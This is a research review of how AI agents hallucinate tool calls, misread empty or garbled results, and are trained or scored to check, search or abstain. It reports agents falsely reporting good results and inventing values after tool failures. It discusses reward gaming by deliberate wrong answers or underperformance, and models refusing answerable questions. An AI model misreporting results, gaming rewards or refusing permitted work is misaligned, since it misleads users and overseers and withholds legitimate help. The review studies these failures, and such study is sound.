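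The models behind these runs are old. Nebius, the AI company that published the collection, reports in *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents* that it used various open-weight models. In later rounds these were mostly Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which it had fine-tuned on earlier runs. One model trained on this data solved 19.2% of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. The best setup in Fan, Zhang and colleagues' *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) solved 69.4% of the full set.

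### Records from newer models

Shan and colleagues also collected newer runs with Qwen3.8-27B and checked them with an automatic detector for hallucinated calls. It flagged 50 of 3,829 actions, or 1.3%, and 46 of the 50 failed immediately. In a larger group of 475 runs, it found calls worth blocking in 79, or about one run in six.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the older ones, because the tasks differ and the detector misses some cases. But in the main test of its accuracy, the detector missed 28% of cases, far too few to explain a drop from 7.9% to 1.3%. The newer model therefore probably makes fewer of these mistakes, although this is only one model.

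Fan and colleagues found that a 2025 model still relied heavily on tools it didn't have. They varied the harness, the software that carries out a model's tool calls. One version had ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files. Another lacked these tools, so the model had to do the same work by typing commands in `bash`, a standard command line.

When Nemotron-3 30B had only the command line, it kept calling tools it had learned to use in training. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 66% of its runs ended after such calls, and its success rate fell to 3.4%, from 13.5% with the ready-made tools. The 550-billion-parameter model in the same family improved without those tools, from 44.9% to 50.6%.

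The smaller model's failure resembles reciting a familiar solution to an altered puzzle. Its input described the tools it had, but a habit from training seems to have overridden that description.

### Errors that look like results

Agents are much better at noticing an error message than a wrong result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults while six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, worked on 24 multi-step tasks. Loud faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool, while quiet faults returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was 20 to 60 percent off.

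Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with loud faults and 58.8% of runs with quiet ones. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs without a planted fault, partly because the environments produced errors of their own. Models with extended reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without it. An added instruction to check every result made no difference in the two models that received it.

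In that experiment, the tools supplied the wrong information. A quiet error can also begin with the agent. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a case from the development of a factory analytics system. A user asked about defects at the bonding station of a simulated production line. The agent, which ran on Qwen3-32B, searched the database for a station called BOND-1. The station's real identifier was S4, so the query ran normally and returned nothing. The agent reported that quality at the station was excellent, when the station actually had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

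This is a clear case of familiarity without knowledge. The model wrote fluently about adhesive curing and the relevant industry standards, but it lacked the identifier it needed for its search.

Chethan then asked the same model 72 questions about six simulated industries, using everyday names such as "the bonding station". When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented one for 31 questions (43%), such as TABLET-PRESS-1 for a machine in a drug factory. Chethan writes that 27 of the 31 led to empty results, which the agent took to mean that there were no data or no problems, and that the other four caused database errors. However, the results table lists the 27 empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers, so it is unclear what happened on some of the questions.

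If the description is right, a search for error messages would have found only four of the 31 invented identifiers. Shan and colleagues began with such a search, and their reviewers examined only the calls it found, so their count leaves out calls that produced no error message. For example, a coding agent that searches a project for a function under the wrong name simply gets no matches, and may conclude that the function doesn't exist. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) points out that a successful tool call doesn't establish that the agent has done the task correctly.

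An empty result may be most misleading when "none" would be a sensible answer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up exact values, such as an account balance, with tools that never returned a usable result. They counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value the result didn't support or a false reason for not giving one.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
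|---|---|
| An error status | 0.0% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

Empty results caused far less trouble here than in Chethan's test, which used different models and different questions. The questions may explain the difference, because a model can easily mistake an empty result for an absence of defects but can't mistake it for a bank balance.

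Sethi and colleagues cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9% by requiring the model to state, before it answered, whether retrieval had succeeded. That might not have helped with BOND-1, because the search had succeeded, but for a station that didn't exist.

### When trying is cheaper than looking

A failed call can itself be a check. Trying to import a package is a quick way to find out whether it is installed, and the error message often indicates what is wrong. In a disposable copy of a project, a failed import also does no damage. But the planning agents that seldom inspected their surroundings could not use failed actions as checks, because a single invalid action ended their attempt.

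Whether to look first then depends on cost. Let L be the cost of a lookup, W the cost of a wrong call and p the chance that the call is wrong. If a lookup always prevents the error, it pays when L is less than pW, or

p > L / W.

Suppose a lookup uses 1,000 tokens, an assumed figure, and a wrong call adds the 22,400 tokens that Shan and colleagues measured. A lookup then saves tokens on average if the chance of error exceeds 1,000 / 22,400, or about 4.5%. In the older runs, 7.9% of calls were wrong, so skipping the lookup would add about 1,800 tokens per call on average, and a lookup before every call would be worthwhile. In the newer runs, 1.3% of calls were flagged, so skipping it would add only about 290 tokens, and the agent should do a lookup only when it has some reason for doubt.

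A lookup that takes its own step probably uses more than 1,000 tokens. Many agents send their whole history back to the model at every step, so the input keeps growing, which *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) calls a token snowball. The recoveries in the older runs took 22,400 tokens over 3 steps, or about 7,500 per step. If a lookup also takes 7,500 tokens, it saves tokens on average only when the chance of error is above one in three. But an agent can list a folder once and use the result for many later calls.

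The rule also holds only if the agent notices the error and the error only wastes tokens. Neither condition was met in the report on the bonding station, where the failed search gave the agent no sign of an error. If falsely reporting good quality does as much harm as wasting a million tokens, a 1,000-token lookup is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.1%. The same reasoning applies to calls that delete files or transfer money, which an agent can't treat as harmless experiments.

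### Checks outside the model

Ordinary software can do some of these lookups with almost no overhead. Shan and colleagues' detector, also called StateMirror, works between the model and its tools.

1. It reads the proposed call, including any Python code the call would run, and lists the preconditions it can identify.
2. It checks each one against the current files, packages and tool definitions, without changing anything.
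3. If a precondition is false, it warns the agent. If it can't tell, it lets the call through.

The researchers tested the detector on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents, 1,401 of which they had confirmed as hallucinated calls. It caught 72% of these, and 94% of the calls it flagged were hallucinated. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action and used no tokens. The best of three language models they tried as judges, Qwen3.7 Plus, caught 53%, and 69% of the calls it flagged were hallucinated. The judges saw only a summary of the project, so much of the detector's advantage probably came from being able to check the project itself. The researchers found the test actions by searching for error messages, so the 72% doesn't cover errors that produced no message.

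To measure how blocking calls affects an agent's work, the researchers took the 79 Qwen3.8 runs with calls worth blocking. They replayed each run up to the flagged call, then let the agent continue while the detector blocked such calls. The table gives averages per run.

| | Detector only recorded warnings | Detector blocked calls |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 739 seconds | 623 seconds |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 |
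| Tokens | 805,000 | 710,000 |
| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 |

Blocking saved 15.8% of the time and 11.8% of the tokens in these runs. Only one run in six had a call worth blocking, so the saving over all 475 runs would be closer to 2% of tokens if the other runs were about as long. The number of solved tasks didn't change, which supports the view that agents can often learn what they need from a failed call. However, 79 tasks are too few to reveal a small difference.

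The same runs give a newer estimate of when a lookup is worthwhile. An average step used about 14,400 tokens, and blocking saved about 95,000 tokens per run, so a lookup that takes a full step would save tokens on average once the chance of error exceeded about 15%. The true threshold may be higher, because some runs probably had more than one blocked call.

Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, describes a simpler check that uses only the list of available tools. It is "closed-world" because it treats that list as complete. The check rejects a call if the tool isn't on the list, if the call includes an undeclared argument or omits a required one, or if a value has the wrong type.

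Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke such errors and counted 322 hallucinated calls. The models invented 34 tools when they wrote their calls as free text, but only 3 when the interface enforced the declared format. The resolver rejected all 322, but Iyer acknowledges that this follows from how the resolver works, so it isn't evidence of how well it would do elsewhere. Because of the choice of prompts, the counts also don't show how common such calls are in ordinary use.

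A call can have the right form and still be wrong. Iyer wrote 400 calls that gave one tool the arguments of another, and 61 passed because the arguments happened to fit the tool named in the call. BOND-1 would also pass if the tool accepted any text as a station.

Chethan closed that gap by giving the tools a list of valid identifiers. The model then invented none, and all 72 answers were correct. Chethan's system also supplied the relationships between stations, standards and types of defect, but Chethan concedes that a plain list would probably have prevented most of the inventions. If an agent asks for BOND-1, it gets an error with the six valid stations and can try again with S4. An invented identifier therefore no longer goes unnoticed, although the agent can still choose the wrong station from the list.

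### When the tools change

Other remedies change the model itself, and these may stop working when the tools change. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested five such remedies on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Three retrained the model and two steered its internal activity. Each had been tuned on one set of tools. The researchers then changed the tools' names, descriptions or arguments, or added similar tools as distractions, always leaving a correct tool available.

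On the original tools, the remedies lowered the error rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points. On the five changed versions, they raised it by a total of 13.0 points, or about 2.6 points per version. Averaged over all six versions, every remedy made the model slightly worse. The models had apparently learned to prefer particular tools more strongly, which helped only while those tools were available.

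Qi and colleagues' own method detects a conflict between the model's habits and the current tools, then increases the model's attention to the tool descriptions. It lowered the average error rate by 23.7 points across the same six versions. They did not test external checks like the resolver. Such a check should adapt when a tool's name changes, because it uses the current list. A detector like StateMirror, however, needs new code for a new kind of tool.

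None of these records or experiments varies how familiar a subject is while keeping the agent's knowledge fixed. Qi and colleagues came closest. They first asked models to name a tool for each task without showing them a list, and measured each model's preference by how consistently it named the same tool. When they replaced that tool with an equivalent under another name, models made more errors the stronger their preference was. When the preferred tool was available, models made few errors however strong their preference was.

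This shows that a habitual choice can mislead a model, but the model didn't lack the fact it needed, because the new tool's name and description were in the prompt. The researchers also measured the strength of each preference but did not control it. Records of ordinary runs reveal even less about the cause. When an agent imports `textual.src`, the record doesn't show whether that library appeared in the agent's training data thousands of times or hardly at all.

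## Training models to judge what they know before they act

The obvious way to stop a model from answering questions it can't answer is to ask it a large set of questions, check its replies, and train it to say "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong. R-Tuning (2024) is a well-known early example.

The model may learn only which questions look hard. If it fails most questions about medieval bishops and few about film stars, it can reduce its errors by declining every question about bishops, even when it knows the answer. People use a similar shortcut. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may report low confidence about questions that seem difficult, regardless of what they know.

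Judging a question by how hard it looks makes a model more reliable on average, but this shortcut fails when the subject is familiar and the model lacks the fact. A question about a film star looks easy, so the model answers it even if it doesn't know the answer. The shortcut also fails when the model learns something new, because a question about an obscure bishop looks just as hard after the model has learned the answer.

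### Learning facts can spoil self-judgement

Fu and colleagues used their yes-or-no score for the feeling of knowing to test what happens to a model's self-judgement when its knowledge changes. They trained seven models, Llama 3.1 8B and six sizes of Qwen2.5, on questions and answers in the ordinary way. Accuracy rose by 2 to 12 percentage points in all seven, but the AUROC of the score fell in six. It fell most in Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.739 to 0.519, which is close to guessing, while that model's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%.

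The training made some models more cautious and others less cautious. Qwen2.5 7B had fewer illusions afterward but more omissions, where it judged that it couldn't answer questions it would have got right. The 32B model had more illusions and about as many omissions as before.

One possible reason is that facts and judgements about them depend on different parts of the network. Fu and colleagues corrupted the subject of each question, then restored the model's normal activity one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the original yes-or-no judgement. The effect peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier research on other models had located facts roughly one-third of the way through. Training on facts mainly changed the early and middle layers, while training on judgements mainly changed the late ones. New facts may therefore change what a model knows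 while its judgement still reflects what it knew before. The parts involved probably overlap, since Hochman and colleagues found that recalling a fact usually depends on several non-adjacent layers.

Damage to the model from ordinary fact training may also explain part of the drop in AUROC, but it can't explain all of it. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 7B learned from 5,000 trivia questions, and its accuracy on 1,000 new ones fell from 67.2% to 54.6%. A gentler method kept accuracy on new questions at 67.9% but still lowered the AUROC from 0.688 to 0.603.

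Training the judgement directly raised the AUROC in all seven models, whether or not they had first learned new facts. But in a supplementary test, two older Llama 2 models stayed at exactly 0.5 after the same kind of training, although they had learned new answers.

### Three stages of training

Fu and colleagues' remedy trains knowledge and judgement separately, then trains the model to use its judgement.

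1. **Teach the facts gently.** The model writes 32 replies to each question. Where a reply contains a wrong answer, the researchers replace only the answer and train the model on those few words, leaving the rest of its own wording alone. They save copies of the model as its knowledge grows.
2. **Teach the judgement on every saved copy.** For each copy, they record which questions it answers correctly, and train one shared add-on to predict this. An early copy may fail a question that a later copy gets right, so the correct judgement changes while the question stays the same.
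3. **Reward the judgement and the reply together.** The model writes a short piece of reasoning, states whether it can answer, and then gives either an answer or an explanation of why it can't. It tries many such replies, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

The second stage addresses the weakness of "I don't know" training. A model can't get all the labels right by noticing that a question looks hard, because the question looks equally hard to every copy.

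In the third stage, on a question the model can answer, it gains 2 points for claiming it can and answering correctly, loses 1.5 for making the claim but answering wrongly, and loses 1 for declining. On a question it can't answer, it gains 0.5 for declining with a valid explanation and loses 0.5 for declining with a poor one. It loses 2 points for a wrong answer to such a question, and 0.5 even for a lucky right one. The reward also includes small adjustments for format and length.

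These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it answers. Let p be the chance that it can answer, and suppose for simplicity that it then always answers correctly, that it otherwise always answers wrongly, and that its explanations are valid. On average,

answering earns 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2,

declining earns 0.5(1 − p) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p.

Answering has a higher expected reward than not answering when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above 2.5 / 5.5, or about 45%. The reward therefore favours answering even when the model is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. To make the model more cautious, a developer would have to raise the penalty for wrong answers.

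The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's results on the 1,000 new trivia questions. Illusions are reported as a share of the questions the model answered wrongly, and omissions as a share of those it answered correctly.

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusion | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.683 | 0.122 |
| After stage 1 | 0.679 | 0.603 | 0.601 | 0.283 |
| After stage 2 | 0.699 | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.187 |
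| After stage 3 | 0.692 | 0.809 | 0.432 | 0.184 |

The final model claimed it could answer about 133 questions that it got wrong, down from about 224. But it also claimed it could not answer about 127 questions that it got right, up from about 82, which offset about half of the improvement. It still claimed it could answer more than four in ten of the questions it got wrong.

The small gain in accuracy is probably luck. Fu and colleagues ran the first two stages four times, and accuracy averaged 67.5%, almost the same as the original model's. AUROC was more stable, averaging 0.777 in those runs and 0.811 in three runs of the third stage.

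### What the trained score still gets wrong

The three-stage method is useful mainly when a model's knowledge changes. EliCal, an existing method that trains a model to express its confidence, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original Qwen2.5 7B without any of the three stages. It lowered accuracy to 62.2%, but the model judged its own answers as well as it did with the three-stage method.

A model that keeps learning also needs more than one round of judgement training. Fu and colleagues taught the model three batches of facts, one after another. When they trained a judgement add-on only after the first batch, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 and its illusion rate rose from 46% to 75%. When they retrained it after every batch, the AUROC stayed at about 0.80 and the illusion rate fell to 20%.

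A more basic problem appeared on questions the model never got right. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 questions and kept the 1,149 questions for which all 16 were wrong. An ideal score would be near zero for each.

| Share of the 16 answers that gave the most common wrong answer | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 840 | 0.41 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 178 | 0.49 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 71 | 0.57 |
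| 0.6–0.8 | 29 | 0.59 |
| Above 0.8 | 31 | 0.81 |

The more consistently the model gave the same wrong answer, the more strongly it judged that it could answer. The correlation was weak (0.24), and the most consistent group had only 31 questions. The answer key may be wrong for a few of these, since an answer the model gives consistently is sometimes right. Still, the direction matches what Koriat's accessibility account predicts for people: the more that comes to mind, right or wrong, the stronger their feeling of knowing.

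Fu and colleagues warn against equating the two. They trained the score to predict correct answers, not to imitate human judgement, and similar behaviour needn't come from a similar process. They did not run this test on the untrained model, so it is unclear whether the training created the tendency or failed to remove it.

Another of their tests resembles priming. They placed short texts in front of 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained a correct answer. With no added text, the average score was 0.60 and accuracy was 40.8%. A related but false sentence raised the score to 0.77, while accuracy fell to 39.7%. An unrelated sentence lowered the score to 0.30, although accuracy rose slightly, to 43.6%. The trained score evidently depends on whether the surrounding text is on topic, even when that text doesn't help.

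This is the study's most direct evidence that a cue can make a model more likely to claim it knows an answer without adding to its knowledge. It doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because a false sentence may also suggest an answer. The sentence also stays in the input while the model judges whether it knows, whereas people in a priming experiment usually have to rely on memory.

### Separating self-knowledge from a habit of saying yes

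Park and colleagues approached the same problem with a different kind of training and stricter controls. They asked the model each trivia question in one conversation and asked whether it knew the answer in a separate one, so it couldn't read its own answer and approve it.

They scored the two replies together. A right answer with a "yes" earned 2 points, a wrong answer with a "yes" earned none, and any answer with a "no" earned 1. If they had rewarded only agreement between the replies, a model could have gotten a perfect score by answering everything wrongly on purpose and saying "no" every time. Under their scheme, a model never gains points by giving a wrong answer in place of a right one.

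To improve the score, they made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, tested each copy, and moved the model's weights towards those of the best copies. They repeated this many times.

Their main measure removes the effect of a general habit of saying "yes":

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of correctly answered questions that the model labeled as known, F is the same share for wrongly answered questions, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that labels both groups as known equally often scores 0, however high that share is. After training, Qwen2.5 3B labeled as known about 71% of the questions it got right and 31% of those it got wrong, which gives a score of 1.02.

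| Model | Right answers | Said "yes" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before | 35.7% | 18.2% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after | 51.2% | 51.4% | 1.02 |

Gemini's two replies agreed on 91% of questions, more than any other model's in the comparison, but mostly because it was usually right and nearly always said "yes". Training raised the scores of all five small open models from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. These scores don't establish that the small models judge what they know better than Gemini does, because a model that is right 93% of the time has few errors left to detect, and those may be the hardest to spot. The training also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B by 15 points, so it changed more than self-judgement.

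The improvement carried over to behaviour that the researchers had not trained. They told the models to reply "I don't know" when unsure, and measured how often each model either answered correctly or abstained when it would have been wrong. This rate rose by 7 to 18 percentage points for the three Qwen models.

Park and colleagues also used questions about invented events to try to rule out cue familiarity. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of these questions, then trained its self-judgement on real trivia only. On the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They argue that the model must have drawn on its new knowledge rather than on familiar wording, because it could not have encountered the events before.

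That conclusion is too strong. The test rules out familiarity from the model's original training, but not familiarity from the lessons that taught it the answers. The model got about half of the questions right, which suggests that the test included both the half it had studied and the half it hadn't. If so, a model that merely recognised the questions it had practised would have done well. A better control would have the model read just as much about the other half without seeing the answers.

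Despite the gain, the share of questions on this test where the two replies agreed fell from 54% to 49%. The model had become better at ranking what it knew, but its cut-off for saying "yes" was wrong for the invented events.

### Judging and then acting

A good judgement is of little use if it doesn't change what the model does next. Psychologists distinguish monitoring one's own thinking from controlling it, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to models. The survey also reports that researchers disagree about whether models have these abilities at all.

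*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied the gap between monitoring and control in nine models. Before solving a problem, each model scored its feeling of knowing from 0 to 1, with instructions not to start working on the problem. After solving it, the model gave a second score for its answer. Models solved problems with higher scores correctly more often, but they did not consistently write shorter or longer reasoning for them. The title's claim that models do not act on what they know is based on this result, although length is only a rough measure of effort.

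They then built a harness to do the acting, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

1. The model gives its feeling of knowing and makes one attempt.
2. A small program, fitted to the model's scores on 100 separate problems, combines the two scores and decides whether to accept the answer or try again.
3. Each new attempt sees the earlier answers and the model's stated doubts about them, but not the earlier reasoning.
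4. If there were several attempts, a final call to a model picks one of the answers.

On 1,859 hard problems in science, coding and images, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% and the cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. Always making four attempts and choosing among them cost $1.42 per question and reached only 53.7%, so the scores helped to direct effort.

It is less clear how much the judgement before solving contributed. In a smaller test of 100 problems, the full system solved 47, a version without the first score solved 45, and a version without the second solved 42. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. A judgement made before any work may also be inherently weak. When Fu and colleagues showed their trained model more and more of its own reasoning on 440 maths problems, the AUROC of its score rose from 0.60 with the question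 alone to 0.91 with all the reasoning.

The harness also helps least when the model is confident, which is where familiarity would do the most harm. It raised accuracy from 16% to 42% on problems where the model doubted its first answer, but accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, where the model was confident. A wrong answer doesn't trigger a second attempt if the model is confident in it, and trying again can't supply a fact the model never learned.

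The method may not suit many models either. Of the nine models, only Sonnet 4.6 passed all of Cao and colleagues' checks on whether the scores ranked problems well and matched actual accuracy.

### Searching only when needed

Several groups have trained small models to decide when they need to look up a fact in Wikipedia. *SAAS* (2026) reports that if the reward counts only correct answers, the model soon searches by default, because needless searches don't lower its reward.

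Penalizing each search has the opposite problem. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards with their own method. They determined whether a search was needed by checking whether the model could answer the question from memory. The table shows Qwen2.5 3B's averages across seven question sets.

| Training | Correct answers | Needless: searched although it could answer from memory | Missed: share of skipped searches where its own answer was wrong |
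|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 38.1% | almost 100% | hardly any skipped |
| Same, minus a charge per search | 33.2% | 23% | 64% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 31% | 55% |

AdaSearch first trains the model to answer with and without searching. The model then answers each training question several times without searching, and AdaSearch labels the question as known if at least half the answers are right. Finally, it trains the model to reason about whether it knows the answer and to say yes or no before doing anything else. Training the model to copy the labels without that reasoning produced worse decisions, especially on question sets that differed from the training set.

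Every method did poorly in the last column. Even after AdaSearch training, the model was wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer from memory. Searching would not have corrected all of these errors, since the model that always searched answered only 38% of questions correctly.

In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the two errors at each step of the model's reasoning. They counted a search as needless if the model reached an equivalent conclusion without it, and as missed if the model did not search and another model found an error in that step. Their error rates are not comparable with Lin and colleagues' because the denominators differ. Wu and colleagues also trained the same model, Qwen2.5 3B, to reduce only one of the two errors.

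| What the training discouraged | Correct answers | Needless, share of searches | Missed, share of steps without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Needless searches only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Missed searches only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Wu and colleagues recommend discouraging both, which gave the highest accuracy. For an agent whose unchecked mistakes have serious consequences, the third row looks better. It has less than half as many missed searches as the fourth, though its accuracy is 0.8 points lower and it makes a few extra searches. Some of the searches counted as missed may be reasoning errors that a search would not have fixed.

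A different approach rewards the model for acting on its own judgement. *MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks the model at each step whether it can answer confidently. The model earns a bonus for searching when it answers no and for giving an answer when it answers yes, but only if the final answer is right. Without that condition, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 39.6% and searches fell from 1.60 to 1.12 per question, as would be expected if the model learned to be consistently overconfident. With the bonus removed altogether, accuracy was 41.9%, so in that test the bonus saved searches without improving the answers. Acting consistently also doesn't help when the model wrongly judges that it knows the answer, because it will then skip the search.

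In *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) reward a model for each search according to how much it helps. The model writes several short conclusions with the retrieved passages and several without them, and they use the probabilities it assigns to its words to estimate how likely each set is to be right. The reward is the difference between the two estimates. The trained model searched 20.9% less than their own version of HiPRAG on questions that need one fact and 6.6% more on questions that need several.

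This idea is attractive because it gives no reward for a search that changes nothing. But it measures estimated reliability, and on-topic text can make a model more confident without improving its answer, as the false sentences did in Fu and colleagues' test. A search that returns a convincing but unhelpful page could therefore be rewarded.

What a model needs to look up also changes during training. *SAAS* finds that fixed penalties for searching fail for this reason, and Lin and colleagues suspect that labels collected before training go out of date. *AutoSearch* (2026) instead gives the highest reward when the model answers correctly with the fewest searches it needs at its current ability. None of these studies separately tested cases where the subject is familiar but the model doesn't know the answer, so it is unclear whether the training helps with them.

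### A proposal for training on familiar-unknown cases

These methods suggest a training scheme aimed directly at familiar-unknown cases. It is a proposal, not a tested method.

The training examples would need to make familiarity useless as a guide to what the model knows. Developers could invent several hundred software libraries and write the same amount of text about each. For half of them, the text would explain the function needed for a later task. For the other half, it would mention the library just as often and describe its purpose, users and other functions, but never that one. An additional set of invented libraries would appear in no text, so that the tasks also included unfamiliar names. The model would then get programming tasks and could write the call at once, look in the documentation, or say that it lacked the information.

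The labels would come from the current model. For each task, developers would run it several times without documentation and several times with it, and record the two success rates, q₀ and q₁. If a lookup costs c, its value is

v = (q₁ − q₀) − c.

The model would receive v for looking and −v for going ahead without looking, on top of the usual reward for completing the task. Missed and needless lookups would both reduce its reward. With invented numbers and a lookup penalty of 0.1, the values might be as follows.

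| Case | Success without lookup | Success with lookup | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar library, function learned | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.08 |
| Familiar library, function never seen | 0.20 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| Familiar library, documentation lacks the function | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

The success rates come from running the code, so a page that only made the model more confident would earn no reward. In the last case, the model should say that it lacks the information, and developers would need to reward that answer separately, and more than a failed guess. They would also have to keep measuring the success rates during training, because what the model knows would change.

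The scheme could fail if the model learns to recognise invented libraries and looks up only those. This is a real worry because the activity Brzezinka measured responded partly to something about invented names themselves. Using real libraries with a few renamed functions would help, although the model might then confuse the old names with the new ones.

The model could also game the reward by doing badly without documentation, if lookups earn more when unaided attempts fail. Park and colleagues guarded against a similar problem, deliberate wrong answers. Measuring q₀ on a separate copy that receives no reward for lookups would remove much of this incentive, but the copy would have to learn the same facts at the same pace.

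Rare disasters are harder to handle. Suppose a file path is right 99% of the time, and the command deletes whatever is there. A lookup raises the success rate by at most 0.01, so a penalty of 0.1 per lookup would train the model not to check. Developers would have to weight each failure by the harm it does, which they may not know in advance.

Running every task many times would also take a lot of computation. Even Sun and colleagues' simpler comparison, which samples only short conclusions, made each training step 14.6% slower than in their version of HiPRAG. If developers later taught the model new facts without repeating the judgement training, the results of Fu and colleagues suggest that its decisions about when to look would become outdated.

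## How to test whether a model checks

To find out whether such training works, developers would have to measure checking directly. The usual accuracy scores can't show that a model checked, because a right answer looks the same whether the model looked it up, recalled it or guessed it. A high refusal rate can't either, because a model can decline many questions without knowing which ones it would get wrong.

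### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a main reason why models still make things up after training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

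*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

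Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Choose a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt. The pt terms cancel, so answering is worthwhile only when p > t.

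With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 70% chance, it loses 0.2 points on average and should decline. Ordinary scoring has t = 0, so there is no penalty and any guess is worth making.

Whether a check improves a model's score can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports an experiment in which models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained unless they judged the two answers consistent. The check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it also cut wrong answers from 44% to 14%. GPT-5's average score therefore falls if wrong answers carry no penalty, but rises from 0.05 to 0.28 if each one loses a point.

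The researchers also told GPT-5 and three other leading models the penalty for a wrong answer. All four declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. Without the consistency check, they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Declining without knowing when

Smaller models may not respond to the penalty at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of training. With the threshold at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

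With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points, so the abstention only looks like caution. When the same models had to answer every question, they were right 35–61% of the time, so abstaining on 91% must have lost many right answers. Moon also gave the models the probability that a particular answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

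Newer and larger models also differ greatly in how readily they decline. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. They asked each question three times with the right answer among the options and three times with a wrong answer in its place. When the right answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% in ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% in ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

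A 63% abstention rate may be reasonable on such specialised questions, but the small increase when the correct option was removed is harder to defend. Astra's overall score implies that it picked the correct option on about a third of the questions when that option was listed. If it had known those answers, removing them should have raised its abstention rate by about 34 points, but the rate rose by 11. Astra may have been choosing the most plausible option on the list.

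Prompts and training can also add refusals that depend little on what a model knows. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding an example of an unanswerable question made 13 models decline 272 answerable questions they had previously answered. Those earlier answers scored 0.70, nearly as good as the 0.75 for questions the models still attempted.

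Thakur and colleagues found something similar in a model trained to abstain. The model declined 395 answerable questions about Minecraft. Before the training, it had answered 43% of those correctly, compared with 50% of the questions it later attempted, so its refusals were only slightly selective.

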